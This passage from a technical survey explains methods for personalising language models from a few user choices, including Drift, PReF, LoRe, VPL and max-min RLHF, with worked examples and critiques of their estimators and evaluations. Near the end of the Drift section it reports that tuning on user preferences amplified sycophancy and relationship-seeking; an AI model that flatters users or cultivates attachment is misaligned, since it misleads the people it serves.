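The small model doesn't write the answer. At each step a larger, frozen model computes its logits, h_LLM, and the small model computes one set of logits for each instruction. The system draws the next token from the softmax of

h_LLM + (1/β) Σ_k λ_k (h_k − h_0).

Suppose the emotional instruction raises a token's logit by 0.5 relative to the neutral one, λ for that attribute is 0.6 and β is 0.5. The larger model's logit then rises by 0.6, which multiplies the token's odds by 1.8. Both models must use the same tokens. The rule also assumes that whatever makes the small model's text more emotional will do the same for the large model's. Because it adds logits token by token, it shares Spectral Souping's weakness when attributes require differently structured answers.

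Kim and colleagues fit weights for all 41 attributes but use only the seven with the largest absolute values to generate text. Each token then takes one pass through the large model and eight through the small one, seven for the attributes and one for the neutral prompt. If computation is proportional to the number of parameters, eight passes through a 1-billion-parameter model take about as much computation as one through the 8-billion-parameter Llama it steers, so Drift roughly doubles the total. With Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, it nearly triples it. The eight passes can run in parallel on a single copy of the small model. Fitting the weights takes relatively little computation, since 50 comparisons need 4,200 scoring passes (100 responses, each under 42 instructions) and no gradients.

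Steering also makes the large model's next-token predictions less certain. Their average entropy rose from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. Kim and colleagues recommend sampling only from the most likely tokens to avoid unreliable ones.

### An estimator that adds up the differences

Drift chooses the weights that maximise

λ·(Δ_1 + … + Δ_n), subject to ‖λ‖ = 1.

A dot product with a fixed vector is largest when both vectors point the same way, so the answer is the sum of the Δ vectors divided by its length. A new choice only adds one more vector to the sum.

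Kim and colleagues derive this from the Bradley–Terry model. They argue that maximising σ(λ·Δ) is equivalent to maximising λ·Δ because the logistic function is increasing. This is true for one comparison, but fitting the model to several means maximising the product of their probabilities, which can fall while the sum of the λ·Δ rises. Suppose one weight vector gives λ·Δ values of 2 and 2 for two choices, and another gives 10 and −4. The second vector has the larger sum, but it gives the second choice a probability of only 1.8%, so its product is 0.018, compared with 0.78 for the first vector.

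Drift's estimator takes the first gradient-descent step of logistic regression, starting from zero weights, then stops and rescales the result. At zero weights, every choice has a predicted probability of one half, so the gradient of the total loss is −½(Δ_1 + … + Δ_n) and the step is in the direction of the sum of the Δ vectors. In later steps of the regression, choices that it already predicts well contribute less to the gradient. The regression weights also approach Drift's direction as the squared penalty (ρ/2)‖λ‖² becomes very strong, because they approach the sum of the Δ vectors divided by 2ρ.

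This is reasonable with a few dozen choices and 41 attributes. The data are then almost always separable, so the regression needs a penalty anyway, and a heavy one keeps the weights from fitting noise. But a developer who tunes ρ on held-out choices can still get Drift's direction at one extreme, and can do better when the data allow it.

The price is that Drift ignores correlations between attributes. Take a library with Concise, Direct and Empathetic, and suppose that the first two are so nearly duplicates that their score differences coincide in every pair the user sees. In ten pairs, one answer is both briefer and more empathetic, and the user picks it nine times. In ten more, the user has to choose between a brief answer and an empathetic one, and picks the empathetic one six times. If every score difference is 1 or −1, the sum is

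8 × (1, 1, 1) + 2 × (−1, −1, 1) = (6, 6, 10),

which gives λ = (0.46, 0.46, 0.76). Brevity has been counted twice. Offered another choice between a brief answer and an empathetic one, Drift adds 0.46 and 0.46, compares the result with 0.76, and predicts the brief one. Without Direct in the library the sum would be (6, 10) and the prediction would be right. Logistic regression puts 1.30 on Empathetic and 0.90 on the other two together, however it divides that between them, and gives the empathetic answer its observed 60%.

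More feedback doesn't correct this. If the score differences between random pairs have a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix C, and the user follows the Bradley–Terry model with weights w, the average Δ is proportional to Cw (by Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables). Drift therefore converges to the direction of Cw, which generally differs from that of w unless the attributes are uncorrelated and equally variable. If a user cares equally about two uncorrelated attributes and the scores of one have three times the standard deviation, Drift gives that attribute nine times the weight. This could matter in practice, because an instruction to write old-fashioned English probably changes the probabilities much more than an instruction to be modest.

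Rescaling to length one causes a separate problem when a user chooses at random. The sum is then pure noise, but Drift scales it up to the same length as anyone else's and so steers the model at full strength in a random direction. A penalised regression would have stayed closer to the reference model.

Kim and colleagues report that logistic regression was unstable and less accurate than their method, but the regression they tested differs from the pairwise one. It labels each chosen response 1 and each rejected response 0, as if responses were good or bad in themselves, and they tested it on one user. Their explanation, that preferences are relative, is a good argument against those labels but not against the pairwise regression, which also uses only differences.

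### Invented personas and six real people

Most of the evidence comes from Perspective, a dataset that Kim and colleagues built from ten written personas. GPT-4 scored answers as each persona would, giving about 7,600 examples per persona, enough to train a "gold" reward model to act as the judge. The choices made by real people come from PRISM. According to *PEARL* (2026), 1,500 people in PRISM rated answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. The average PRISM user supplies only 19.5 pairs, so Kim and colleagues picked six who had more than 50.

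With 50 examples, Drift predicted about 70% of held-out choices, more than a reward model trained on 500. According to the caption, this result is for a single PRISM user, but no PRISM user has close to 500 examples, so at least the 500-example result presumably comes from Perspective. On Perspective, ordinary reward models stayed below 60% with fewer than 500 examples, and the gold model exceeded 85% with the full data. For the six PRISM users, Drift did clearly better than reward models trained on up to 40 pairs, which did little better than chance. The ordinary reward models and the models that Drift prompted were all small, with 1 or 2 billion parameters.

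For the writing test, each method had 100 examples per persona. Drift's answers beat those of the unsteered model in 61% to 63% of cases, with either the gold reward model or GPT-4 as judge. The figure was 51% to 53% for direct preference optimisation and 52% to 54% for picking the best of ten samples with a learned reward model. Reinforcement learning on that reward did worse than the unsteered model. The RLHF methods had little data in this test, and Kim and colleagues accept that RLHF may overtake Drift when data are plentiful. They wrote in their preprint that Drift "significantly outperforms" RLHF baselines, but in the abstract of the version published in November 2025 they call its performance "comparable".

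The six real people never saw an answer that Drift wrote, so there are only case studies. In one, a user who asked about the American Civil War preferred a reply that acknowledged disagreement to one that disclaimed all opinions. The unsteered model promised a neutral overview, while the steered one called the topic sensitive and offered to take the Confederacy's or the Union's point of view. That fits the user's choice, but one could probably find a similar explanation for many pairs of answers. A more useful result is that GPT-4, given PRISM users' descriptions of themselves and their stated preferences, predicted only about 57% of their choices. Learning from choices seems to pick up something that people leave out when they describe themselves and their preferences.

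### A retest with fewer choices

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, reran Drift with its own attribute list on randomly chosen PRISM users, who had about 20 pairs each. They kept a fifth of the pairs for testing. The figures are the percentages of held-out choices that each method predicted:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's past choices in the prompt | 57.2 | 59.3 | 54.8 |
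| Reward model for each user | 54.8 | 58.9 | 49.6 |
| Drift | 59.0 | 61.3 | 56.2 |
| EXACT | 66.6 | 65.9 | 66.4 |

Drift beats pasting the user's history into the prompt by one to two points. EXACT also uses the user's choices, but it needs no small model. It adds the names of three attributes to the large model's prompt, choosing them based on the earlier question most similar to the new one. On a second dataset, of summaries, a version of EXACT that used the same three attributes for every question did about as well as Drift, so most of EXACT's advantage there seems to come from changing the attributes between questions.

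I would not rely on the decimal places in these accuracies. Each run has 40 comparisons, four for each of ten users, so chance alone should move the accuracy by around eight points between runs. Yu and colleagues report standard deviations of one point or less over three runs with different users, which is hard to reconcile with such small samples.

### What an instruction can express

Drift's list is broad but arbitrary. It has entries for conspiracy theories and for putting technological progress first, but none for tables, headings or bullet points. Some entries also overlap. Yu and colleagues note that Direct often goes with Concise, Formal with Respect, and Analytic with Engineer or Code. Drift's estimator handles such near-duplicates badly.

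*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-4o the training part of a questionnaire, which contains 50 or 64 questions with their possible answers. GPT-4o proposes 20 attributes on which the answers differ, such as the use of analogies or historical context. A small model then rates each answer on each attribute, and a convex regression, which extends the Bradley–Terry fit to more than two options, finds the user's weights. With 50 training choices, each among four explanations, this method predicted 75.3% of a simulated user's held-out choices, compared with 72.0% for a fully fine-tuned reward model. With 64 choices, each among three moves in a role-playing game, the figures were 69.4% and 63.9%. Fitting the weights for eight users took seven seconds on an ordinary processor. So prompted attributes work with a proper regression on a few dozen choices. However, *FaST* doesn't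 test Drift's estimator on the same scores, and it uses the weights to fine-tune a model for each user instead of mixing logits.

An instruction can bring out only what the model already does. Telling a small model that it is an expert engineer may change its vocabulary but won't add any knowledge of engineering. If an instruction barely changes the model's predictions, the two log-probabilities are nearly equal and the attribute has almost no effect. A negative weight is also ambiguous, because moving away from "concise" could lead to useful detail or to padding.

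The neutral prompt may not be the best contrast either. *Training-Free VLM Personalization via Calibrated Residual Decoding* (2026) personalised models that answer questions about images by comparing their outputs with and without a user's profile. For one 3-billion-parameter model, putting the profile in the prompt gave an average accuracy of 83.8%. Contrasting that profile with an empty one raised accuracy to 85.0%, and contrasting it with another user's profile raised accuracy to 88.4%. By analogy, contrasting a "concise" prompt with a "detailed" one might isolate length better than contrasting it with "You are an AI assistant", but nobody has tested this for Drift.

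It is largely unknown whether trained specialists would do better. Kim and colleagues compared their prompted attributes with five scores learned from HelpSteer2, a dataset of ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The prompted attributes predicted users' choices better, even when limited to five. But Drift picked its five for each user from about 40, while the HelpSteer2 five were the same for everyone, so the result is stronger evidence for a wide choice of attributes than for prompting. In the Personalized Soups study, merged specialists had a higher average win rate than a model with the preferences in its prompt, though that model lacked Drift's amplification. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) applies a similar contrast to a model trained on one user's data, so it needs the training run that Drift avoids.

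Kim and colleagues call the lack of repeatable tests with real users a major obstacle. *PRISM-X* (2026) has since run a blind test with people, though it tested models fine-tuned on PRISM preferences, not Drift. The participants consistently preferred the tuned models, but the tuning also amplified sycophancy and relationship-seeking. "Sycophant" is one of Drift's 41 attributes. If a user's choices reward flattery, the weight on "Sycophant" will rise, and a developer can set it to zero before the model writes anything. Some flattery may remain, however, if those choices also raised the weights on "Empathetic" and "Respect".

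## PReF and LoRe: weighting reward functions instead of policies

The systems described so far start from preferences that somebody has named, such as brevity or warmth. A developer can instead look for the ways in which users actually disagree and learn reward functions that capture them. Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF), the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, writes the reward of user i as

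r_i(x,y) = w_i1 φ_1(x,y) + … + w_iJ φ_J(x,y).

All users share the J base rewards, φ_1 to φ_J, and each user has their own reward weights w_i. One small neural network takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs all J base rewards. The network can only score answers, so generating a personalised answer requires a further step.

### Finding the base rewards

PReF starts from a table with one row per user and one column per comparison. An entry is 1 if the user chose the first answer and 0 if they chose the second. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of user i choosing the first answer in comparison m are w_i·Δ_m, where w_i holds the user's weights on the J base rewards and Δ_m holds the differences in those rewards between the two answers. The table of log-odds can therefore be computed from J numbers per user and J per comparison. For 84 users, 100 comparisons and eight base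 rewards, that is 1,472 numbers instead of 8,400.

A small example shows how disagreement reveals the base rewards. Four users judge four pairs of answers. The first two pairs each contain a short answer and a long one, and the other two each contain a polite answer and a rude one. Users 1 and 2 like short answers, users 3 and 4 like long ones, and everyone likes politeness. If we write 1 when a user chooses the short or polite answer and −1 when they choose the long or rude one, the rows are (1, 1, 1, 1) for users 1 and 2 and (−1, −1, 1, 1) for users 3 and 4. This table is the sum of two patterns. The length pattern comes from multiplying the user weights (1, 1, −1, −1) by the pair values (1, 1, 0, 0), and the politeness pattern comes from multiplying (1, 1, 1, 1) by (0, 0, 1, 1).

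Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way to find such patterns in any table, in order of strength. It uses no information about what the answers contain. Shenfeld and colleagues keep the J strongest patterns, which give starting weights for every user and starting differences for every comparison. They train the network to reproduce those differences from the text of the answers, then adjust the network and all the users' weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

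This last fit is the non-convex one mentioned earlier. With random starting weights, performance varied much more from run to run, especially for new users. A penalty on the squared length of the weights also reduced the variation. The penalty alone can't determine the scale of the weights, because halving them all and doubling all the base rewards leaves every prediction unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter. It presumably helps because training starts from balanced values and stops after 500 or 1,000 steps.

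The SVD gives only an approximate starting point. As printed, the algorithm decomposes the table of zeros and ones and uses the result as log-odds. A pair that splits users evenly would then start at log-odds of about 0.5, or a 62% chance for the first answer, instead of 0, or 50%. Recoding the choices as 1 and −1, as in the example, would remove this bias, but the joint fit can correct it even without this change.

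Even a perfect fit doesn't determine what each base reward means. In the example, base rewards for "brief and polite" and "long and polite", with different weights, would explain the choices as well as length and politeness do. To interpret them, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the directions in which the base rewards of their answers varied most, and had GPT-4 describe the answers at the two ends of each. The descriptions included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which resemble the traits used to create the data. A developer who wants to switch off flattery, as in Drift, would first have to find the direction that represents it.

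The method also works better for common tastes than for rare ones. SVD ranks patterns by how much of the table they explain. If only one user in a hundred has a taste, it explains about a hundredth as much as an equally strong taste that divides all users. If J is small, the rare taste probably gets no base reward, and then no choice of weights can express it.

### Fitting a new user and choosing the questions

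For a new user, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only w, using the penalised convex regression described earlier. It also chooses which pairs to ask about, picking the pair whose predicted log-odds could have the largest error given the user's earlier choices.

Let H be the Hessian of the penalised loss for the choices so far, evaluated at the current weights. H is large in directions that the questions have covered well. The uncertainty about a candidate pair is proportional to the square root of ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, so PReF selects the pair with the largest value for the next question.

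Suppose the library is the earlier one of brevity and warmth, ρ = 1, and the user has made one choice, with Δ = (2, −1). Another pair with the same Δ has ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ = 2.6, while a pair with Δ = (1, 2), which is equally long but at right angles to the first, has 5. PReF would therefore show the user the pair with Δ = (1, 2). If no existing pair lies in the least explored direction ν, the system can try to write two answers, one with base rewards close to ½ν and the other with base rewards close to −½ν.

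The rule comes from a confidence region for the true weights, based on work on logistic bandits, systems that learn while choosing what to try. The proven region contains a factor that grows exponentially with the number of base rewards, so it gives little information about how accurate the weights are. But the factor is the same for every pair and doesn't affect which one PReF picks. The rule ignores how predictable the user's choice is, so a pair can rank first even if the model already gives one answer a 99% chance of being chosen. The user's choice will then probably change the weights very little.

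In a test with simulated choices, 15 selected questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. This reduction in questions applies to the regression, so a library of specialists could use the same selection rule with its own score differences.

### Tests with simulated users and volunteers

Shenfeld and colleagues built a dataset called Attributes from seven pairs of opposite traits, such as verbose and concise or humorous and serious. Each of 84 simulated users had two traits from different pairs, and GPT-4o judged 100 pairs of answers on each user's behalf. The base-reward network was a 0.5-billion-parameter model from the open Qwen 2.5 family. They held out a fifth of the users and a fifth of the answer pairs for testing.

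With fewer than ten choices from a new user, PReF ranked answers better than a pooled reward model did. Its area under the ROC curve, a measure on which guessing scores 50%, was 10–15% higher. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many comparisons to match PReF. PReF's answers also beat unpersonalised ones more often than the pooled model's answers did, with a win rate more than 25% higher.

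The second dataset was based on PRISM, the collection of real people's ratings that Drift also used. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts and so rarely judged the same answers, which means the rows of the table barely overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o read the participants' profiles and make about 110,000 choices for them, covering about 3% of the table. These simulated choices may not match the participants' own well, since GPT-4 predicted PRISM users' real choices badly in the Drift study. PReF's win rate was about 10% higher than a pooled model's. Its answers beat unpersonalised ones in 76.7% of cases after five choices and 80.2% after ten, compared with 61.9% for putting the participant's own instructions in the prompt. When each user supplied 40 choices, using more than six base rewards did little to improve predictions of their choices.

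In PReF's human study, volunteers judged answers by their own taste, unlike the people who tested the merging methods. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. The main text gives their number as 28, but the appendix gives it as 25. Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two answers apiece and picked the better answer or neither. PReF selected the first 15 prompts and used the choices to fit the volunteer's weights. The other 15 prompts were random, and each paired a default GPT-4o answer with a personalised one. The volunteers didn't know about this change. The personalised answers won 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

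The interval is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would produce, so the volunteers must have differed a lot. A histogram confirms that some nearly always preferred the personalised answer, while others were almost indifferent. The base rewards came from the simulated Attributes users, which may explain why they suited only some volunteers.

The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. GPT-4o can't be tuned this way, so Shenfeld and colleagues had it revise each default answer according to many random combinations of traits, then picked the revision with the highest reward for that volunteer. Some of the 67% could come from the revising itself, or from traits that nearly everyone likes, such as confidence or enthusiasm. Showing each volunteer the answers picked for somebody else would have separated these effects from personal taste.

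### LoRe and the use of real comparisons

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same weighted sum but doesn't require users to judge the same pairs. It runs each answer through a frozen, ready-made reward model, which turns the text into a vector e(x,y) of 4,096 numbers. A matrix V then computes the base rewards:

(φ_1, …, φ_J) = V e(x,y).

Similar answers have similar vectors, so two users can both provide evidence about V even if they judged different answers. Bose and colleagues fit V and all the users' weights together, averaging the loss within each user first so that people with many comparisons don't dominate. Adding a new user again requires only a convex fit.

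Unlike PReF, LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to one. Because weights can't be negative, opposite tastes need separate base rewards. A new user's reward must also be a weighted average of the base rewards, so someone with a more extreme taste than any of them gets the nearest available mixture.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. One of them, PersonalLLM, has 1,000 simulated training users and 1,000 simulated new users. Each user's tastes are a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which fits LoRe's assumption that tastes are weighted sums of reward functions. In the most diverse setting, with nine comparisons per user, LoRe predicted 93.3% of new users' choices, compared with 86.4% for a pooled model. The pooled model's high score suggests that the simulated users mostly agreed, probably because every comparison pairs the highest-scored answer with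 the lowest-scored one.

The second dataset contains choices that 40 real annotators, half of them new to the system, made between summaries. With 50 comparisons from each new annotator and 150 from each of the others, LoRe predicted 66.7% of the new annotators' choices and the pooled model predicted 64.3%. The third dataset is PRISM with people's real ratings. LoRe's reported accuracy for new users there was 71.0%, ten percentage points higher than the pooled model's, with fewer than four comparisons from each user.

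That result has not held up in a later test. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, reran several methods on PRISM while developing their own, called VRF. The table also includes VPL, explained below, and PAL, which represents each user as an ideal point and scores answers by how close they come to it. The figures are percentages of new users' choices that each method predicted:

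| Method | Reported by Bose and colleagues | Reported by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 61.0 | 60.2 |
| VPL | 58.2 | 58.8 |
| PAL | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 59.7 |
| VRF | – | 61.6 |

LoRe's scores differ by more than eleven points between the tests, while the other methods' scores differ by less than two. Lee and colleagues trained a smaller language model instead of using the frozen vectors, but this lowered the pooled model's score only slightly. Their new users also supplied more comparisons, nearly ten on average, which should have helped LoRe. Lee and colleagues had an interest in a strong result for VRF, so their test isn't neutral, but a gain of ten points from four choices would need independent replication.

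In their test on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, the pooled model predicted 90.5% of new users' choices, LoRe 88.6% and PReF 81.1%. PReF reached 94.4% for users in the training data, so it had learned those users' weights well but transferred poorly to new users. Factorising the reward leaves less to learn about each user, but badly estimated weights can still predict worse than no personalisation.

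One reason may be that the base rewards have to represent both the preferences people share and those on which they differ. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the two and analyses each. With this split, a new user could start from the shared preferences, and a few noisy choices would affect only the part that differs between people.

### Encoders, priors and uncertainty

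A weighted sum can't express every taste. Someone may like jokes in short answers and dislike them in long ones, which no weights on "humour" and "length" can capture unless a third base reward represents their combination. Variational preference learning (VPL), introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), lets the reward depend on the user more flexibly. An encoder network reads a few of the user's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian distribution over a vector z. A second network computes the reward r(x,y,z) from the answer and z together.

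Training optimises the two networks to predict the user's other choices, with a penalty if the distribution of z moves far from a common prior. For a new user, the encoder produces z in one pass, without a regression. The spread of the distribution also indicates which questions would be most informative. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed to reach the same performance.

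Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on language with two simulated users, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty, and kept only the pairs on which the users disagreed. A pooled reward model based on GPT-2, a small early language model, predicted 49.8% of the choices, which is about chance, as expected when the users always disagree. VPL predicted 74.7%. With four types of user, the pooled model predicted 53.5% and VPL 61.5%. VPL only had to distinguish between two or four types of user that were in its training data, which is easier than learning an individual's taste.

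They also found that the learned rewards were much larger for some values of z than for others, which disrupts the training of a policy that has to serve all of them. They therefore replace an answer's reward with the average probability that this user would prefer it to the other answers in the data. This is the Borda count introduced at the start, computed from one user's predicted preferences instead of a population's.

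On the Attributes data, VPL scored 78% after five choices and 80% after both ten and twenty, while PReF rose from 77% to 83% and then 85%. A regression can keep using new evidence, but VPL's encoder can only do what it learned to do with the number of comparisons it saw in training. According to Lee and colleagues, VPL can also suffer posterior collapse when feedback is sparse, where the encoder gives nearly the same distribution for everyone. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this, partly by letting z influence the reward more when the evidence about the user is strong.

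VRF combines an encoder with the weighted sum. It represents the user and each base reward as Gaussian distributions, and gives a base reward more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's. It also makes predictions less confident when the base rewards disagree. If m is the weighted average of the score differences and v their weighted variance, the predicted probability is

σ(m/√(1 + 0.39v)).

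For example, with two equally weighted base rewards and differences of 3 and −1, m is 1 and v is 4. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts 73% and VRF predicts 65%. However, v measures conflict between base rewards, not a lack of data, so a new user gets the same reduction as someone with the same weights whose thousand choices show that both rewards matter equally.

VRF's predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than those of a pooled model. On PRISM, the average gap was 2.7 percentage points for VRF and 8.4 for the pooled model. Lee and colleagues don't report this measure for LoRe or PReF, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from handling uncertainty. VRF also computes a user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for the methods that fit them by optimisation. This difference is too small for a single user to notice,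 but it matters when refitting a million users at once.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) keeps the regression but learns good starting weights from many users, then adapts them to each new user. If the base rewards are fixed and the fit has one minimum, the starting weights matter only when the fit stops early. They then act much like a prior centred on a typical user, so a person who has made few choices gets weights close to the average user's instead of equal weights.

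### One policy for the worst-off group

All these methods need some feedback from each new user. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) instead train one policy for everyone and try to protect users with minority preferences. They first prove a lower bound on what a group loses when training uses a pooled reward. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the feedback shrinks.

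Their method sorts users into groups without knowing who belongs together. It starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices. It then refits each model to its assigned users and repeats both steps. In three tests with 60 simulated training users from two groups, it had sorted everyone correctly after the fourth round. Reinforcement learning then maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off:

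max_π min_u E[r_u(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The benefit is clearest when one group is small. With groups of equal size, a pooled reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, it predicted 71.6% and 42.0%, which is worse than guessing for the minority. Policies trained on that reward beat the original model in 55% of cases by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's. The max-min policy did so in 57.5% and 60%. GPT-4 judged only 50 prompts, so each win rate could easily be off by ten points.

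A max-min policy still gives everyone the same answers. If 60% of users prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and both groups care equally strongly, it would write short answers half the time, so each group would get the wrong length half the time. A max-min policy suits products that don't identify their users or that must treat everyone alike. Personal weights can do better for anyone willing to make a few choices.

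The max-min rule also depends on how the rewards are scaled, because a group whose reward model outputs low numbers always looks worst off. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by normalising each reward so that it equals β log(π_k/π_ref), the implicit reward of a specialist trained on it. The paper proves that the best max-min policy is then a log-linear mixture of the specialists, so a developer with a library doesn't need another round of reinforcement learning. After normalisation, the objective for group k equals −β KL(π ‖ π_k). The max-min policy therefore minimises the largest of these divergences. The same library can serve individuals, with weights learned from their choices, or a whole population, with weights computed from the specialists alone.

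### When reward weights and mixture weights agree

Suppose each specialist π_k is the exact optimum for its reward r_k, and all specialists share the same reference model and β. Then r_k is that specialist's implicit reward, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. With λ = w, the earlier formula for log-linear mixing over whole responses gives the optimal policy for a user with reward weights w, so weighting the policies is equivalent to weighting the reward functions.

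In an appendix, Bose and colleagues use this to replace LoRe's base rewards with base policies. They arrive at the same regression on log-probability ratios as Spectral Souping, with the weights on the simplex. When the weights sum to one, π_ref cancels out and only the specialists remain, as in *MPO*. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* covers weights with any sum.

As a check, suppose three equally likely answers have brevity rewards of 2, 0 and 1 and warmth rewards of 0, 2 and 1, with β = 1 and w = (0.5, 0.5). The user's reward is 1 for every answer, so the best policy gives each a probability of one third. The brevity specialist gives them 66.5%, 9.0% and 24.5%, and the warmth specialist gives them 9.0%, 66.5% and 24.5%. Log-linear mixing multiplies the square roots of these probabilities, which gives 0.245 for each answer, or one third after normalising, and so matches the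 best policy. Averaging the probabilities instead gives 37.8%, 37.8% and 24.5%, which does not match it.

If the specialists were trained with different values of β, the formula becomes λ_k = w_kβ_k/β, where β is the target value and β_k is the value used to train specialist k. A specialist trained with twice the target β has moved only half as far in log-probability, so it needs twice the weight.

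Specialists are rarely exactly optimal. Suppose training stopped when a specialist's log-probability ratios were half of what they should be. A user with w = 1 on its reward then needs λ = 2. Fitting the weights to the specialist's log-probability ratios would find this value, but fitting them to the original reward function would give λ = 1 and shift the policy only half as far as it should. A developer who plans to mix specialists should therefore fit the weights to these ratios, even if the original reward functions are available. Reweighting can't repair errors that change how a specialist ranks answers. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* bounds the loss from imperfect specialists in terms of how far they are from the optimal ones.

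The match also fails when the system mixes logits token by token, as the example of the two openings showed, or when it averages parameters. Weighting reward functions also requires an approximation, because w determines how answers are scored but not how to generate them. A common method is best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. If 10% of the model's answers are short and a user cares only about brevity, the best of eight will be short 57% of the time. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the exact optimum would be short more than 99.9% of the time.

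An advantage of best-of-N over mixing is that only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change which answer wins. N sets how strongly the system personalises, so the careless and the careful user from earlier would get the same treatment if their ratios were the same.

### What each route requires

Weighting reward functions depends on other people's data from the start. PReF needs many users to judge the same pairs, which few datasets provide, while LoRe, VPL and MaxMin-RLHF need only a record of which comparisons came from the same person. A library of specialists needs neither, since a developer can collect comparisons about brevity, for example, from anyone. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) notes that two common families of personalisation benchmarks provide each user's past texts but no comparisons, so methods such as PReF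 and LoRe can't run on them. On a third, the paper's own method, which uses only a user's history, performed as well as VPL to within the noise.

| Route | Data before the new user arrives | Work for each answer | Main memory cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear mixing | Comparisons for each dimension | Run K specialists for every token | Base model and K adapters |
| Parameter merging | Comparisons for each dimension | Run one merged model | K adapters and the merged model |
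| PReF | Many users' choices on the same pairs | Generate and score several answers, or steer the tokens | Writing model and reward network |
| LoRe | Many users' choices on any pairs | Same as PReF | Writing model and reward network |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Choices grouped by user | Run one shared model | One model |

Adding a dimension takes much less memory when weighting reward functions than when weighting policies. In LoRe, a base reward is one row of 4,096 numbers, or about 8 kilobytes at two bytes each, which is roughly a thousandth the size of a LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter specialist. But weighting reward functions also requires keeping a separate reward model in memory, which may be as large as the model that writes the answers.

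Which method takes less computation depends on N, the number of candidate answers, and K, the number of specialists. Generating eight candidates takes eight passes through the model per token of the final answer, plus the scoring, while mixing 20 specialists takes 20. The system can generate the candidates in parallel, but it has to finish and score all of them before it can show the user the first word. With a mixture, it can show each token as soon as it is chosen.

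Shenfeld and colleagues generated answers using best-of-N sampling on Attributes and a method that steers the model while it writes on PRISM. Bose and colleagues tested only how well LoRe predicts choices, without generating any answers. They suggest, but did not test, training one policy for each base reward and combining these policies for each user, which would turn LoRe's base rewards into a library of specialists.

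## Weights that change with the prompt or the token

With few exceptions, the systems described so far learn one set of weights per user and apply it to every prompt. This doesn't work for a user who wants brief answers at work and warm ones at home. Suppose this user chooses between a brief answer and a warm one ten times in each place, picking the brief one nine times at work and the warm one nine times at home. Overall, the user has picked each kind ten times out of twenty, so the best fixed weights give each a 50% chance of being picked, both at work and at home.

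A gating function, or gate, computes the weights from the context instead. A simple gate turns the prompt into a vector c(x) and applies

w(x) = softmax(G c(x) + b),

where G is a learned matrix and b a learned vector. The softmax is the step that turns logits into probabilities, so the weights are positive and sum to one. A gate together with the models it weights is a mixture of experts, and the experts here are the specialists of a library.

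### Expert layers inside one model

"Mixture of experts" more often refers to a design within a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models. An ordinary transformer layer passes every token through the same block of parameters. An expert layer contains many alternative blocks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If u is the vector that represents the token on entering the layer, the output is

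h = u + Σ_i g_i(u) E_i(u),

where the sum runs over the selected blocks E_i and g_i is the router's weight for each. The model can then have many more parameters than it uses for any one token.

Such a block produces an intermediate vector, not a probability for the next token, so it has no implicit reward and can't score an answer by itself. It usually doesn't represent a preference either. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, cite analyses in which the blocks specialised more in particular tokens and syntax than in subjects. They point out that pre-training spreads tokens evenly across the blocks, which discourages specialisation. To personalise three mixture-of-experts models, they first trained only the routers on answers written for stated preferences, then trained the blocks that the routers selected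 most often. The models still received each preference as text in the prompt. The specialists in a library are whole models, so a developer can tune each one for a named preference and check what it writes.

### Averaging probabilities or log-probabilities

Spectral Souping and Drift add up logits, but the gated libraries below average probabilities. The difference shows when two specialists choose among three tokens:

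| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Second specialist | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Equal probability mixing | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.275 |
| Equal log-linear mixing | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

Log-linear mixing favours B, the token that both specialists accept, and makes it more likely than either specialist does. Probability mixing can't do that, because it amounts to picking a specialist at random and drawing the token from it. Probability mixing suits a user who would be happy with either specialist's answer, but log-linear mixing is probably better for a user who wants brevity and warmth in the same sentence.

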